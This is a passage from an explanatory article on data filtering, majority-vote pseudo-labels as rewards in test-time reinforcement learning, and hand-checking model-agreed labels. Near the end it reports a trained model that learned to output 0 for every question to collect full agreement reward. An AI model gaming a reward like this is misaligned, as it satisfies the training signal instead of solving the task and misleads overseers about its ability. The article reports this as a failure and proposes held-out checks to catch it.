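The most extreme example comes from Brodley and Friedl's data on bush fires in Australia, where the task was to grade each day from 1 (no fire) to 8 (a severe fire). The unfiltered training data contained 972 days with a fire, 16 of them in the top two grades. The majority filter kept about 49 of the 972 and practically none of the 16. The decision tree's accuracy on test data still rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, but this is misleading because about 70% of days have no fire, so a model that nearly always predicts "no fire" scores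 well. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the grades couldn't be distinguished from the weather data or that the grading was too subjective.

Newer filters can be just as drastic. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), pairs of models from different companies extracted data from 210 columns of historical print. A filter based partly on their agreement kept only 60 columns and dropped those with unusually complex layouts. Agreement rose from just over 75% to about 86–88%, partly because the filter removed columns with agreement below 70%.

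Heavy filtering can still be worthwhile. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) describes a filter that trains four models on different parts of the data to find doubtful labels. On one corpus, it removed more than a third of the training set, and the final model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) rose by 0.013. That score was 0.135 higher than after random removal. The filter evidently found many bad labels, though the paper also warns against removing too much.

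One way to limit the loss is to keep the disputed cases and study them. *BETA-Labeling for Multilingual Dataset Construction in Low-Resource IR* (2026) does this and treats agreement between models as a sign of confidence, not proof.

### The majority answer as a reward

Some training methods use agreement as the reward itself. The best known is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. For each question without a known answer, it works like this:

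1. The model writes 64 answers.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Each answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0.
4. Training on 32 of the answers makes the rewarded ones more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

The voters here are all samples from one model, so they share its faults. Even so, training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly. After training, its single answers were also more accurate on average than the original model's majority vote.

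This works even though the majority is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for 37% of problems at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the majority answer was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly got a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". But it can't fully explain why the method works, because whenever the majority is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer.

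Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation. Each training step combines many questions, and the wrong labels had little in common, so they mostly cancelled out. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Over a whole run, however, true labels worked better than majority labels. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's majority vote on a standard maths test had risen from 74.7% to 84.5% with true answers, but only to 77.2% with majority rewards.

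Taking more votes doesn't help when the model itself favors the wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this bias from chance errors in a small sample. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time with 5 votes and about 95% of the time with 65. A large wrong majority looks just as reliable as a large right one, and the paper concludes that telling them apart generally requires outside information.

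Training can then make the wrong answer permanent. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that if the majority answer to a question never changes, the model eventually gives that answer every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches a similar result. Neither proof covers the case where training on other questions changes the majority answer, which is how Wilson and colleagues' model improved.

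Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while training three models. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Most of the overall gain came from more consistent answers to problems the models could already solve. A small Llama model was affected most. It got worse on 54% of the problems in one maths benchmark, even though its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

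These findings look much less encouraging than Wilson and colleagues' results, perhaps because Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same small sets of problems. Wilson and colleagues used new problems at each step and warn that errors may accumulate when training reuses problems.

Lin and colleagues propose using the rate at which majority answers change from one step to the next as a warning sign that needs no labels. When the small Llama model trained on the maths benchmark described above, the correct answer made up 41% of its samples while majority answers were still changing often, and 3% once they had settled. For that model, changing the rewards in response to this signal cut the share of problems that got worse from 60% to 28%. But the signal only measures whether the vote is settling, and a vote can also settle on the right answer.

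Another approach replaces the vote with a rule that can sometimes select a correct minority answer. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) does this by scoring each answer on how it relates to the others. This raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for the majority reward.

After long training, agreement can stop indicating that an answer is correct. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained on science questions learned to give the final answer 0 to every question, which earned the full reward because all its samples agreed. In one example, its reasoning correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but its final answer was still 0. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same kind of collapse, in which the reward jumped just as accuracy on new questions fell. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also found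 a sharp decline under majority rewards.

### Checking agreed cases by hand

The simplest remedy for shared errors is to have people check a random sample of the cases where the models agree. If 1.2% of the agreed labels are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about 2 wrong labels on average. If 5.2% are wrong, it will contain about 10. Many projects check only the disagreements, which can't reveal this difference.

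Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) ran such a check for *SynthAVE*, a data set of product descriptions at Amazon. A program generated 12,726 descriptions, each with a label for whether the text supported a claim about the product, contradicted it or did neither. Seven language models, each with three different prompts, voted on the labels. The vote matched the program's label for 11,310 products, which went into the data set without review. An expert decided the labels for the other 1,416.

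An expert then checked 400 of the matching cases and rejected 12 of the labels. None of the 12 came from the 100 cases on which all 21 judges had agreed. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the unreviewed labels are wrong. They report that a second annotator, who didn't see the expert's decisions, rejected 5. That count seems too low, because the two annotators gave the same label in 395 of the 400 cases, which implies that the second rejected at least 7.

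The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The labels were probably this good because the program's label had to match too, and the program erred differently from the judges.

Unanimous labels may sometimes be wrong even if a check of 100 finds no errors. If 3% of them were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. Results also vary by task. In the earlier test of nine judges on sentence pairs, 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, so a good result on product descriptions is weak evidence about labels for another subject.

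A random sample can easily miss a fault in a rare kind of case. In the bush fire example, 200 random days from the filtered data would include about 5 with a fire and almost certainly none with a severe one. It makes sense to sample rare classes separately and to check some of the discarded cases. For a model that trains on majority rewards, the equivalent check is to test it on a small set of questions with known answers, kept out of training. This test would quickly have exposed the model that answered 0 to everything.
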